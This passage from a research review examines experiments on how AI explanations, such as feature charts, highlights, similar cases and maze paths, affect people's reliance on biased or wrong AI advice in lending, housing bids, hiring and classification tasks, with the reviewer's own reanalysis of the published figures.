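| Change when participants saw charts | Gender in the profile | University in the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating (1 to 5) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
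| Share who disagreed because of gender unfairness | +33 points* | −3 points |
| Approvals of women | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Approvals of men | −4 points | 0 points |
| Parity ratio | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Expected accuracy | +4 points* | +2 points* |

When the chart showed gender, participants rated the system almost one point less fair but still approved fewer women. Their approval rate for five women fell by 13 percentage points, equivalent on average to two out of three participants approving one woman fewer. When the chart showed university, the approval rate fell about half as much, and participants saw no more unfairness than those without charts.

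Participants' decisions were still fairer than the model's in every condition. Seeing the charts lowered their ratio towards the model's 0.67, compared with seeing no explanations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise unfair predictions.

There is a simpler possibility, which is that participants with charts followed the model more often for everyone. Let *k* be the share of "on time" predictions that participants overturn and *l* the share of "late" predictions they overturn, and suppose both are the same for men and women. Then

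women approved = 0.4(1 − *k*) + 0.6*l*

men approved = 0.6(1 − *k*) + 0.4*l*

Women receive more "late" predictions, so they lose more approvals when participants stop overturning those predictions. If the charts lowered *l* by 31 points and *k* by 14, women's approvals would fall by 13 points and men's by 4, as they did when the chart showed gender. Reductions of 21 and 14 points would reproduce the changes seen when the chart showed university. This calculation is not in the paper, and a 31-point reduction is large enough that participants may plausibly also have treated women differently. The published tables can't be used to check this, because they divide approvals by gender but not also by the model's prediction.

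### Reasons participants gave

After four of the ten applicants, one for each combination of gender and prediction, participants explained their answer in their own words. Their comments on universities fit rationalisation best. Participants who saw a red bar next to a women's college wrote that the applicant hadn't gone to a good college, or that her college history was a major reason to expect late payment. When the bar for a mixed college was blue, participants wrote that the applicant had gone to a good college.

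Participants without charts relied on their own impressions. One had never heard of Kenyon College, and another thought a mixed college was not especially prestigious, although the model counted mixed colleges in an applicant's favour. Goyal and colleagues used only liberal arts colleges with similar rankings so that prestige would not distort the results. The opinions of participants with charts therefore probably came from the bars, which reflected only the gender of each college's students.

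*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) formally defines an explanation as a factor of proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected attribute but every real person it applies to has the same value of that attribute. An explanation that cites attendance at a college with only women students meets this definition, but a reader can recognise this only with background knowledge about the college. One participant, who had part of that knowledge, thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about gender bias, but couldn't tell from the charts whether the prediction was biased.

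Participants without charts rarely mentioned gender. Many of those with charts wrote that they had tried to ignore it, and when they mentioned it in judging a woman, they usually answered "complete" or "neutral". The additional rejections therefore probably came mostly from participants who were thinking about something other than gender, or from neutral answers about women who the model predicted would pay late.

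Ignoring gender is also difficult because a participant has to imagine the prediction without the gender bar, and the screen didn't show nine of the model's features. After the disclosure, one participant decided that the negative bars other than gender still pointed to late payment, which is at least a coherent way to ignore gender. Others agreed with the "late" prediction because there were more negatives than positives, although the balance would have been positive without the biased feature.

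### Accuracy when gender predicts repayment

The rise in expected accuracy might suggest that participants with charts made better decisions. It depends heavily on how Goyal and colleagues calculated accuracy. Their profiles combine real borrowers with invented genders, so no true outcome exists for the edited profile. They estimated a probability of timely repayment instead:

P(on time | *x*, *x\**) ∝ P(on time | *x\**) · P(on time | *x*) / P(on time)

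*x* stands for the real features and *x\** for the invented gender or university. The symbol ∝ means the result must still be scaled so that the probabilities of paying on time and paying late add up to 1.

Suppose half of all borrowers pay on time, and an applicant's real features suggest a 60% chance. In the invented data, women have a 40% chance of paying on time and men have a 60% chance. For a woman, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.48 for paying on time and 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.48 for paying late, so her probability of paying on time is 50%. For a man with identical finances, the two values are 0.72 and 0.32, so his probability is 69%.

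A participant who rejects the woman and approves the man therefore does at least as well on this measure as one who approves both. The four-point gain is partly due to the researchers making gender predictive. It doesn't show that the charts helped people judge borrowers' finances. It also can't show appropriate reliance as defined earlier, because no individual prediction is simply right or wrong.

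### What disclosure changed

To measure the effect of disclosure, Goyal and colleagues compared each participant's second set of ten decisions with the first.

| Charts | Feature | Disclosure | Fairness rating | Women approved | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Gender | Bias | −0.29 | +6 points | +0.09 |
| No | University | Bias | −0.21 | +3 points | +0.04 |
| No | University | Bias and correlation | −0.42* | +8 points | +0.06 |
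| Yes | Gender | Bias | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| Yes | University | Bias | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
| Yes | University | Bias and correlation | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |

Participants who had seen gender on the charts already considered the system unfair, and the disclosure hardly changed their ratings. But it led them to approve more women, which suggests that people can notice a bias without knowing how to correct it. Unlike the charts, the disclosure gave them a target, the 80% rule.

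Parity improved most when participants had charts of university profiles and learned about both the bias and the colleges. Expected accuracy fell by one or two points in this group, which is unsurprising because rejecting women raises this measure. After this disclosure, participants called the negative weight on women's colleges unfair in many written comments. Some still accepted the prediction or chose "neutral", and some couldn't remember which colleges were mixed. One thought that if the AI was discriminating, it probably had a good reason.

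These results don't establish that disclosure needs charts to work. For gender, the estimated gain in parity was 0.09 both with and without charts, and neither estimate passed the threshold. For the full disclosure about universities, the estimates were 0.16 with charts and 0.06 without. That difference of 0.10 has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so it could be due to chance. The groups without charts were also smaller, which made a real effect harder to detect.

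A second problem is that no group judged another ten applicants without receiving a disclosure, so practice may account for part of the change. The first survey may account for another part, because everyone had to say whether the system was fair across genders and which features might have caused bias.

The most useful comparison for designers of lending systems is between participants who had both charts and disclosure and those who had neither. With direct bias, having both lowered the fairness rating by 1.01 points but changed parity by only 0.01. With indirect bias and full disclosure, the rating fell by 0.46 points and parity rose by 0.03 (p = 0.31). Accuracy, wrong approvals and wrong rejections did not change significantly either. A rough 95% interval for the change in parity in the indirect case is −0.04 to +0.10, so a modest benefit is still possible.

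The large gain from disclosure thus mainly offset the loss the charts had caused. Goyal and colleagues recommend explanations and disclosure to help people recognise bias, but did not find that the combination made decisions fairer. If a lender shows charts anyway, disclosure appears to limit the harm. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), covered in a later section, tests another way of showing people a model's bias, in parole decisions.

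People who trusted AI more before the study made less equal decisions on the first ten applicants under both kinds of bias. They were also less likely to notice the indirect bias. Men approved slightly fewer women than other participants did, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

### Bidding for rooms from Black and White hosts

*The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) found a pattern similar to the fall in approvals of women, but with real prices and with race as the sensitive attribute. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on invented data. Participants acted as travel agents who bid for one-night stays in New York City. Each listing came with 21 features, including the host's race, and a photograph of a person of that race.

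The client had a budget of $200 for a listing with one bed or $250 for a larger one. The participant earned half the difference between the budget and the bid if the bid reached the host's secret asking price, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy was therefore to guess the asking price and bid just above it.

The asking prices came from Airbnb listings. Black hosts charged $136.50 on average and White hosts $196.80. Among listings that Wang and colleagues had matched on size, reviews, neighbourhood and other features, the averages were $134.60 and $161.80. A participant who made lower bids to Black hosts could therefore earn more, much as a participant in the loan experiment could score better by rejecting women.

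The researchers trained two linear models to predict the asking price. They let the high-bias model reproduce the racial gap and constrained the low-bias model to give Black and White hosts nearly the same distribution of predicted prices. They then randomly assigned participants to five groups. A control group worked without AI, and the other four used one of the two models, with or without explanations. The explanations used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its features. Features that raised the predicted price had a red background, and those that lowered it had a blue one. For the high-bias model, the explanations consistently showed that the host being Black substantially lowered the predicted price. For the low-bias model, they showed that race had very little influence.

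Participants bid on ten listings with this help and on ten more without it. Two of the first ten were nearly identical apart from the host's race, and participants saw them one after the other. For each participant, the researchers divided every bid by the client's budget, then subtracted the average for White hosts from the average for Black hosts. A negative number means lower bids to Black hosts.

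| Median disparity in bids | Low-bias AI | High-bias AI | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten listings | −0.004 | −0.082 | −0.011 | −0.023 |
| The matched pair | −0.008 | −0.032 | 0 | −0.036 |

The control group's bids were close to equal. The high-bias model made them more unequal (p < 0.001), although participants were again less biased than the model. Explanations widened the disparity further, both across all listings (p = 0.025) and in the matched pair (p = 0.032). With a $200 budget, a disparity of −0.036 means bidding about $7 less for the Black host's listing. Across all ten listings, explanations moved the median disparity by only about $2.40, while switching from the low-bias to the high-bias model moved it by nearly $16.

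Wang and colleagues also measured the AI's influence on each bid as (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*), where *b* is the participant's bid, *a* is the AI's predicted price and *c* is the control group's average bid on the same listing. For example, if the control group bids $120 on average and the AI predicts $100, a bid of $110 is halfway between the two, so the influence is 0.5.

When the high-bias AI's prediction was below the control group's bid, participants followed it more closely for Black hosts than for White hosts, with a median difference of 0.092, compared with close to zero for the low-bias AI. Explanations seemed to increase this difference, but the evidence was marginal (p = 0.061). If they did, participants would be giving the same system's advice more weight when it disadvantaged Black hosts than when it disadvantaged White hosts, rather than just following it more overall.

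The evidence on explanations is weaker than the evidence on the model's bias. The researchers analysed 459 of the 678 participants, after excluding those who failed an attention check or bid below $20. They report an effect of explanations averaged over the two models. If explanations work by making people accept race as a reason for a lower price, they should do so mainly with the high-bias model, where race was prominent, but the average alone isn't enough to tell whether they did.

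### After the AI is gone

On the last ten listings, when nobody had AI help, the five groups' bids no longer differed significantly in fairness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bias may not have persisted because participants never found out during the task how well the AI's predictions had served them, and because they had used the AI for only ten listings. Longer experience with a biased system could have a different effect.

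Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, found changes that persisted after the AI's recommendations stopped. Their 294 participants played hiring managers and chose between two candidates in each of 60 trials, first 20 alone, then 20 with recommendations, then 20 alone again. Each profile showed a photograph and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. In 14 of every 20 trials, the candidates were a man and a woman. During the middle phase, the supposed AI always recommended the man to some participants and the woman to others.

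Half of the conditions added counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the recommendation. A typical one said that the other candidate would have been recommended if their education score had been higher. The explanations mentioned only aptitude, although the candidates' gender had decided the recommendation. Participants followed the AI 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified.

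In the last phase, participants who had seen no explanations favoured the same gender as the AI had, while those who had seen explanations leaned towards the other gender. This is not clearly an improvement, since they had moved from one bias towards another. The shift is also hard to explain as deliberate resistance, because only eight of the 294 participants detected the gender bias. That count may be too low, since it relied on an optional question about whether they had noticed anything about the tool.

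The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why only one effect persisted. Kuhl and Bush used twice as many assisted decisions, made people choose directly between a man and a woman, and gave a recommendation that always followed gender. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they also compared participants with their own behaviour before using the AI.

### Why the loan and biography results differ

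In Schoeffer and colleagues' biography experiment, when participants saw gendered words, they gave lower fairness ratings and overrode the AI more often, and the gaps between men and women were smaller. In the loan experiment, a chart that named gender lowered fairness ratings by a similar amount, but participants approved fewer women. Perceived unfairness therefore isn't enough to make people override an AI, because other effects of an explanation can outweigh whatever effect it has.

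The experiments disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Gendered words clearly raised overrides only when compared with task-relevant words, whereas the loan results come from comparing charts with no charts. That leaves a conflict between a fairly clear fall in approvals of women and an uncertain rise in overrides.

In the loan experiment, the closest equivalent to comparing gendered with task-relevant words is comparing charts that name gender with charts that name a university. Parity fell by 0.13 with the gender charts and by 0.10 with the university charts. The difference of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.06, so there is no evidence that naming gender protected women. The comparison is imperfect because the two models were different and the university was a proxy for gender.

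The fairness measure cannot explain the opposite results. Schoeffer and colleagues reported error gaps, but we can calculate demographic parity from the override rates in the previous section for the 12 biographies that follow the stereotype, counting "professor" as the favourable decision.

| | No highlights | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women labelled professors | 49.3% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
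| Men labelled professors | 68.5% | 75.0% | 66.8% |
| Parity ratio | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Gendered words brought decisions closer to parity and also reduced the error gaps. These ratios use averages over all participants, whereas Goyal and colleagues averaged the ratios calculated for each person. That could change the exact values but is unlikely to reverse a difference of this size. The reverse calculation isn't possible because the loan paper doesn't report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately for men and women.

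The invented link between gender and repayment also does little to explain how people behaved. Participants could learn about the link only from the model's predictions, the charts and the disclosures, which would have looked the same if the link had been real. In the housing experiment, the price gap was real, and explanations still made bids less equal. Gendered words also predicted occupation in the biographies. The invented link mainly affects how to interpret accuracy, as the example of the two borrowers with identical finances shows.

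**Neutral answers** could account for some of the fall in approvals when the chart showed gender. Suppose a participant would have answered "probably complete" about a woman, but notices that gender counted against her and switches to "neutral" because the whole prediction seems dubious. If the model predicted late payment, the answer then counts as a rejection instead of an approval. People judging biographies had to choose an occupation and could not answer "neutral".

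This can't be the whole reason. Approvals also fell when the chart listed a university, although those participants did not see more unfairness. Explanations also worked against Black hosts in bids for rooms, which have no neutral option. Goyal and colleagues could test the idea by counting neutral answers separately, which their published tables do not do.

The other features on the chart remain a strong candidate explanation. A participant who discounts "she" and "husband" in a biography has no other highlighted reason to accept the recommendation. A participant who discounts gender on a loan chart can still justify the same decision using the amount, the job and the state. The comments about other negative bars fit this explanation, as does the housing experiment, where race was one of 21 features. But the explanation remains untested because no experiment here varied the number of acceptable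 features while keeping the sensitive one.

Participants could also check the advice more easily in the biography task than in the loan and housing tasks. A biography contains most of the evidence about a person's occupation, and participants could read it. Few people know how a borrower's state or college relates to late payment, or what a stranger in New York charges for a room. The coloured bars may be the best information they have, even when they dislike one of them. The existing data can't distinguish this explanation from the one about other features, because the loan and housing experiments showed a mix of features and also used an unfamiliar task. An experimenter could separate the two by adding gendered words to the task-relevant highlights in the same biographies. If people then accepted more advice than they did with gendered words alone, the mixture would matter even when they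 can check the advice.

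## Experiments on plausible explanations where no social group is involved

When an explanation highlights the word "she", people may reject the recommendation because it seems wrong or because it seems unfair. Experiments with huskies, beer reviews and mazes involve no social group, so unfairness is not a reason to reject the advice. They can show whether people accept advice more readily because its explanation looks relevant, and whether an explanation that looks irrelevant helps them catch mistakes. The results depend largely on how easily people can check the explanation against the case.

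### Snow behind the wolves

The paper that introduced LIME contains the best-known case of an explanation exposing a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

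The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier was right on eight and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

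| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students were right to lose trust, because a classifier that relies on snow will fail on huskies in snow. But they judged the classifier as a whole and never had to accept or reject an individual prediction. No group saw a good classifier with odd highlights, so we can't tell whether the students would have distrusted that one too. Answering the same questions twice may also have changed some minds.

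Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar test with the newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. They trained one classifier on the original messages and another on a version with many of the accidental cues removed. The first did better on the newsgroup test messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on websites about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers who compared explanations from both were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world, even though the other had scored higher on the newsgroup test. Relevance is a useful guide to how well a classifier will do on new material, but it may be much less useful for deciding whether a particular recommendation is correct.

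### Meaningless highlights on cats and dogs

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) varied the highlights in explanations independently of the system's accuracy, to separate the effects of the two. The 60 participants, all students, reviewed 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier, which was right 95% of the time for half of the participants and 70% for the others. Some participants saw red boxes over eyes, ears and snouts, some saw boxes over the background or patches of fur, and some saw no boxes.

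The participants could tell cats from dogs themselves, so they could see how often the labels were wrong. Afterwards they predicted whether the system would correctly classify each of 50 new photographs. They also estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage.

Participants who had seen meaningless boxes predicted more mistakes than those who had seen meaningful boxes (p < 0.01) or no boxes (p < 0.001). They also gave lower percentage estimates than the group without boxes (p < 0.05). Meaningful boxes made no clear difference compared with no boxes. Perhaps people assume that a system looks at the animal until something suggests otherwise, so they learn something new only from meaningless boxes. But with about ten people in each combination of accuracy and highlights, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from meaningful boxes.

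Nourani and colleagues treat the lower predictions as underestimates because the participants had seen the true accuracy for themselves. But the lower predictions for the new photographs aren't obviously mistaken. Someone who notices that a classifier uses trees can sensibly expect it to do worse on other pictures, just as the wolf classifier would. The percentage estimates are harder to justify this way if participants thought the question was about the labels they had already checked. Neither prediction measures reliance, because participants didn't have to decide whether to follow the system.

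### Reasons without information

People may also accept something merely because it comes with an explanation. In a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing.

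*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect in a nutrition app. Thirty participants planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

| Explanation | Example of the wording | Chose the salad |
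|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 of 10 |
| Placebo | The app needs these details "because they are necessary for the algorithm" | 4 of 10 |
| Real | The app uses age, weight and height to work out calories and nutritional values | 4 of 10 |

Trust ratings followed the same pattern, with the placebo and real groups close together and mostly above the group without explanations. However, each group had only ten people, and an exact test on the published counts gives p ≈ 0.09 for the difference in salads between the placebo group and the group without explanations.

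The placebo also had some content, a promise that the mother would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for her, so they may have been responding to the promise. The experiment can't show over-reliance, because the salad was neither a right nor a wrong answer. If the effect is real, it should be strongest where little is at stake. Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk decision to match the small request at the copier, and they leave riskier decisions, such as medical ones, to later work.

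They also suggest that researchers compare real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation. Without a placebo, researchers can't tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the content of the explanation or from the mere presence of a reason. This problem applies to the loan experiment but not to the comparison between two kinds of highlights in the biography experiment.

### When the highlights conflict with intuition

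Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people use an explanation while they decide, which none of the experiments above shows. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, they asked 26 people to think aloud as they worked. Half used a census profile to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read biographies from BIOS, the collection used in the biography experiment, and chose each person's occupation from psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. The census profiles listed sex and race, and a few participants discounted predictions that gave gender a high weight, but the study was not about fairness.

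Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same 16 in a different order with an AI prediction for each. Eight of the predictions came with a LIME bar chart or highlighted words. The other eight came with the two most similar cases from the training data, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right on 10 of the 16, although its accuracy on new data was 80.8% for incomes and 75.4% for biographies.

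Chen and colleagues found three kinds of intuition in what people said, each of which could lead to an override.

- Intuition about the outcome: one participant knew that some truck drivers earn well and decided to ignore a prediction that contradicted this.
- Intuition about features: another saw that the system had picked up "university" but missed "adjunct" in "adjunct clinical lecturer", and took this as a sign that the person was not a professor.
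- Intuition about the AI's limits: several became suspicious when the system had misclassified the similar cases.

When people override a prediction because of the features in its explanation, they think a highlighted feature should not count, or should count more or less than it does, and treat that disagreement as evidence against the prediction. This can lead to errors even when the disagreement is trivial. One participant objected that "the weight for occupation is not high enough", though few people could say how high it should be. In 95 decisions with feature-based explanations, both the AI and the participant's own first answer were right. In six of them, participants still ended up wrong, mainly because they objected to something in the explanation. When explanations showed similar cases instead of features, this happened in none of 88 decisions.

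The following percentages of correct answers come from the counts that Chen and colleagues published for each combination of first answer and AI prediction.

| | Incomes, features | Incomes, similar cases | Biographies, features | Biographies, similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right: alone | 74% | 72% | 72% | 63% |
| AI right: with AI | 86% | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| AI wrong: alone | 36% | 46% | 44% | 51% |
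| AI wrong: with AI | 18% | 38% | 23% | 49% |

With feature explanations, participants were about as accurate overall as when they worked alone, going from 61.1% to 60.6% for incomes and from 60.0% to 64.4% for biographies. With similar cases, their accuracy reached about 71% in both tasks, which was better than either the participants or the AI did alone. When the AI was right, participants made 114 correct decisions out of 130 with each kind of explanation. The whole advantage of similar cases came from decisions where the AI was wrong. Participants got 34 of 78 of these right with similar cases, compared with 16 of 78 with features. Part of that advantage existed before they saw any explanation, because they had happened to do better alone on the decisions where they later saw similar cases (38 correct against 31).

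In the feature condition, participants began with the right answer in 31 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong, and they gave it up in 18 of those 31. In eight of the 18, they commented that their own intuition was weak. In six, they found the explanation agreeable, three times after looking at only some of the features. In the remaining four, they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway. So an irrelevant-looking feature isn't enough to make people override the AI, because they also need enough confidence in their own answer.

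Similar cases helped mainly by showing participants the AI's errors on those cases. In 23 of the 78 decisions with wrong predictions, the AI had misclassified both of the similar cases on the screen, which never happened when its prediction was right. Participants answered correctly in 20 of these 23. In the other 55, they were correct only 14 times (25%), close to the 21% with feature highlights. The benefit therefore seems to come from seeing the true answers to similar cases, which feature highlights don't contain. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier study using only examples the model had classified correctly found no such benefit.

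The feature displays also indicated when the AI was more likely to be wrong, but participants rarely used this information. The AI was wrong in 41 of 64 decisions when the weights for and against its prediction nearly cancelled out, compared with 37 of 144 otherwise. Participants gave the correct answer in 9 of those 41 decisions, a similar rate to the 7 of 37 otherwise. They also did not always prefer the explanations that helped them more. Seven of the 11 who liked features better had made better decisions with similar cases.

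This is a small, exploratory study of mostly highly educated people who knew about machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made them more attentive than usual. No group saw predictions without explanations, so the fall in accuracy from 44% to 23% when the AI misjudged biographies may be due to the wrong advice itself, with the highlights adding little. The study does support a comparison between two kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations should do worse where people are unsure of their own answer and the display shows no obvious sign that the system has failed.

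### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is a much larger study and does include people who saw the AI's advice without an explanation. It tested 1,626 crowd workers on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were mostly positive, judging the same for book reviews, and answering four-option logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and confidence, found out after each answer whether they were right, and earned more for better results. Some also saw an explanation.

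Participants who worked with the AI and saw its confidence score did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not measurably improve their performance further. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with only the confidence score and 88% when the words behind the recommendation were also highlighted (p = 0.24). The difference was not significant in the other two tasks either.

Although the totals were similar, for beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Because the AI is right more often than wrong, a small gain in accuracy on its correct recommendations can offset a larger drop on its mistakes. With *a* = 0.84, following one percentage point more of the correct recommendations makes up for overriding 0.84/0.16 ≈ 5 percentage points fewer of the wrong ones. On the LSAT,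 where *a* = 0.65, it makes up for about two.

Book reviews were the exception, where highlighting raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own. They saw the AI make obvious mistakes, received feedback, and may have learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the participants who judged books said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT. The general finding should therefore weaken when people can spot the AI's mistakes.

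One of the researchers replaced the phrases LIME had selected with more convincing ones picked by hand. For beer reviews, the share of participants who called the explanations useful rose from 38% to 53%, but participants made no better decisions. Of 409 people whose comments the researchers analysed, 138 mentioned using the explanations, and only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

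A confidence score may help people tell good advice from bad more than an explanation does. In both sets of reviews, the AI made seven of its eight mistakes on the 25 reviews where it was less confident. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) found that confidence had a stronger effect than the kind of explanation. They reanalysed decisions about loans and job applicants by 242 people who had seen either the features behind each prediction or a more general account of the model, such as rules. When the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8, while showing features instead of the general account multiplied them by about 1.5. Every participant saw some explanation, so this doesn't show that features are better than no explanation.

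Cau and Spano also report that when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, features reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking and increased it among those who do. This finding rests on 133 decisions and an interaction with p = 0.041. The paper gives over-reliance rates of 11% to 28%, but the coefficients in its table imply rates above 60% for hiring. The pattern may be worth testing again, but it is too uncertain to guide how explanations are designed.

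### Mazes, where a wrong explanation is visibly wrong

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. Solving the task or verifying the advice takes work, while following the advice takes none. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes verification much easier. In many earlier experiments, the explanations didn't do this. Reading an argument about a passage, for example, takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

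The experiments used mazes with four possible exits, on grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall. The first experiment had 340 participants.

Without explanations, people accepted wrong exits more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighted paths clearly reduced over-reliance only in the hardest mazes, where the estimated effect was 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). If this is in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, the path cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit to about a sixth. The estimate for medium mazes was 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08), so the path may have helped there too, and the data don't firmly establish that the benefit grows with difficulty.

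Further experiments changed the cost of checking and the reward for being right:

- Some participants read the path as a list of words ("left, up, right") instead of seeing it on the maze. They accepted more wrong exits than those with highlighted paths, and about as many as those with no explanation.
- In the hardest mazes, 15 people saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall. None of them accepted a wrong exit, though each had only three chances to do so.
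- When the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, over-reliance fell, both with and without highlighted paths.

The results fit the argument about effort, but it matters just as much that the maze explanations showed whether the advice was right. A complete path that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right, and every wrong recommendation came with a path that visibly failed. Feature highlights don't show whether a prediction is right, because right and wrong predictions both have influential words. An explanation can therefore reduce over-reliance only if checking it is easier than doing the task and wrong advice tends to produce explanations with flaws that people can see.

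This would account for several of the other results. When the AI had misclassified the two similar cases that Chen and colleagues used, the cases met both conditions, and participants caught nearly all of those mistakes. Snow in the background was also easy to see, and relying on it was a real flaw in the wolf classifier. The highlights in beer reviews were easy to read, but a mixed review contains positive phrases even when it is negative overall, so a wrong recommendation can come with a sensible highlight.

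### Written reasons

Language models can now write a fluent reason for almost any answer, but none of the experiments in this section used such text, so they can't show how much it raises acceptance of wrong answers. The closest equivalent is the LSAT task of Bansal and colleagues. They shortened a test-preparation book's explanations of the correct answers to at most two sentences, then wrote supporting arguments for the wrong options in the same tone and at about the same length. When the AI recommended a wrong option, participants who read the argument for it did worse than those who saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence.

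The written directions of Vasconcelos and colleagues were tedious to check, but they didn't raise over-reliance above the level without explanations. One likely reason is that directions such as "left, up, right" don't make the exit seem more plausible to a person who doesn't trace the route, whereas an argument can persuade someone who never checks it.

A language model's rationale is closer to the LSAT arguments than to the directions. It should increase acceptance of wrong answers when it contains plausible general claims that the reader can't easily check, and it might reduce acceptance when it includes a sum or quotation that is visibly wrong. A later section covers whether the rationale describes how the model reached its answer. To measure the rationale's effect on reliance, an experimenter would have to give some people the answer alone and others the answer with its rationale, then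 compare how often each group accepts wrong answers and right ones. A third group, given the answer with an equally long rationale that gives no reasons, would show how much of any change comes from the reasons.

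## How reliance varies with the group of the person being judged

Without highlights, participants in the biography experiment overrode 49.3% of the AI's recommendations about women and 31.5% of those about men in the 12 biographies that follow the stereotype. Researchers measuring how highlights change this difference have to use those 18 points as the baseline. Gender may not have caused the difference, however, because the AI recommended "teacher" for all of these women and "professor" for all of these men. To isolate the effect of group membership, researchers have to vary it separately from the recommendation and either leave out the explanation or keep it the same.

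### Résumés with the bias reversed

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) separated the two by having a simulated AI favour White candidates in some rounds and candidates of another race in others. Their 528 American participants screened résumés for 16 jobs, half well paid (such as sales engineer) and half badly paid (such as housekeeper). In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth lacked the qualifications. Names and memberships of student and heritage societies signalled race. The researchers had asked 40 other people to rate the work histories and used the four most similar for each job.

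Participants first chose without AI, then completed three rounds with AI recommendations but no reasons. One round was neutral. In the severe round, the AI recommended both candidates of one group and neither of the other. In the moderate round, it favoured either White candidates or the other group, about as often as three real language models had favoured White candidates when the researchers tested them.

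Anyone who avoids the unqualified candidate has to choose either two White candidates and one other, or one White candidate and two others. The table gives the estimated share of choices with two White candidates.

| What the AI recommended | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
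| Mostly candidates of the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only candidates of the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants overrode a severely biased AI about equally often whichever group it favoured. For well-paid jobs, they overrode it 9.6% of the time when it favoured White candidates and 9.3% when it favoured the others. For badly paid jobs, the figures were 15.2% and 13.8%.

In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson sums up the results by saying that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". Participants' choices did differ significantly from the AI's only in the severe rounds, but that doesn't show that they noticed severe bias and resisted it. Let *r* be the share of recommendations that favour White candidates, and suppose people go against a share *q* of them in either direction. Then

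share choosing two White candidates = *r*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *r*)*q*

When *r* is 100%, a *q* of 10% lowers the result to 90%, a drop that is easy to detect. When *r* is 74%, as in the moderate rounds for well-paid jobs, the same *q* lowers it only to 69%, because overrides in the two directions partly cancel out. This pattern of significant results could therefore appear even if people overrode both kinds of advice equally often.

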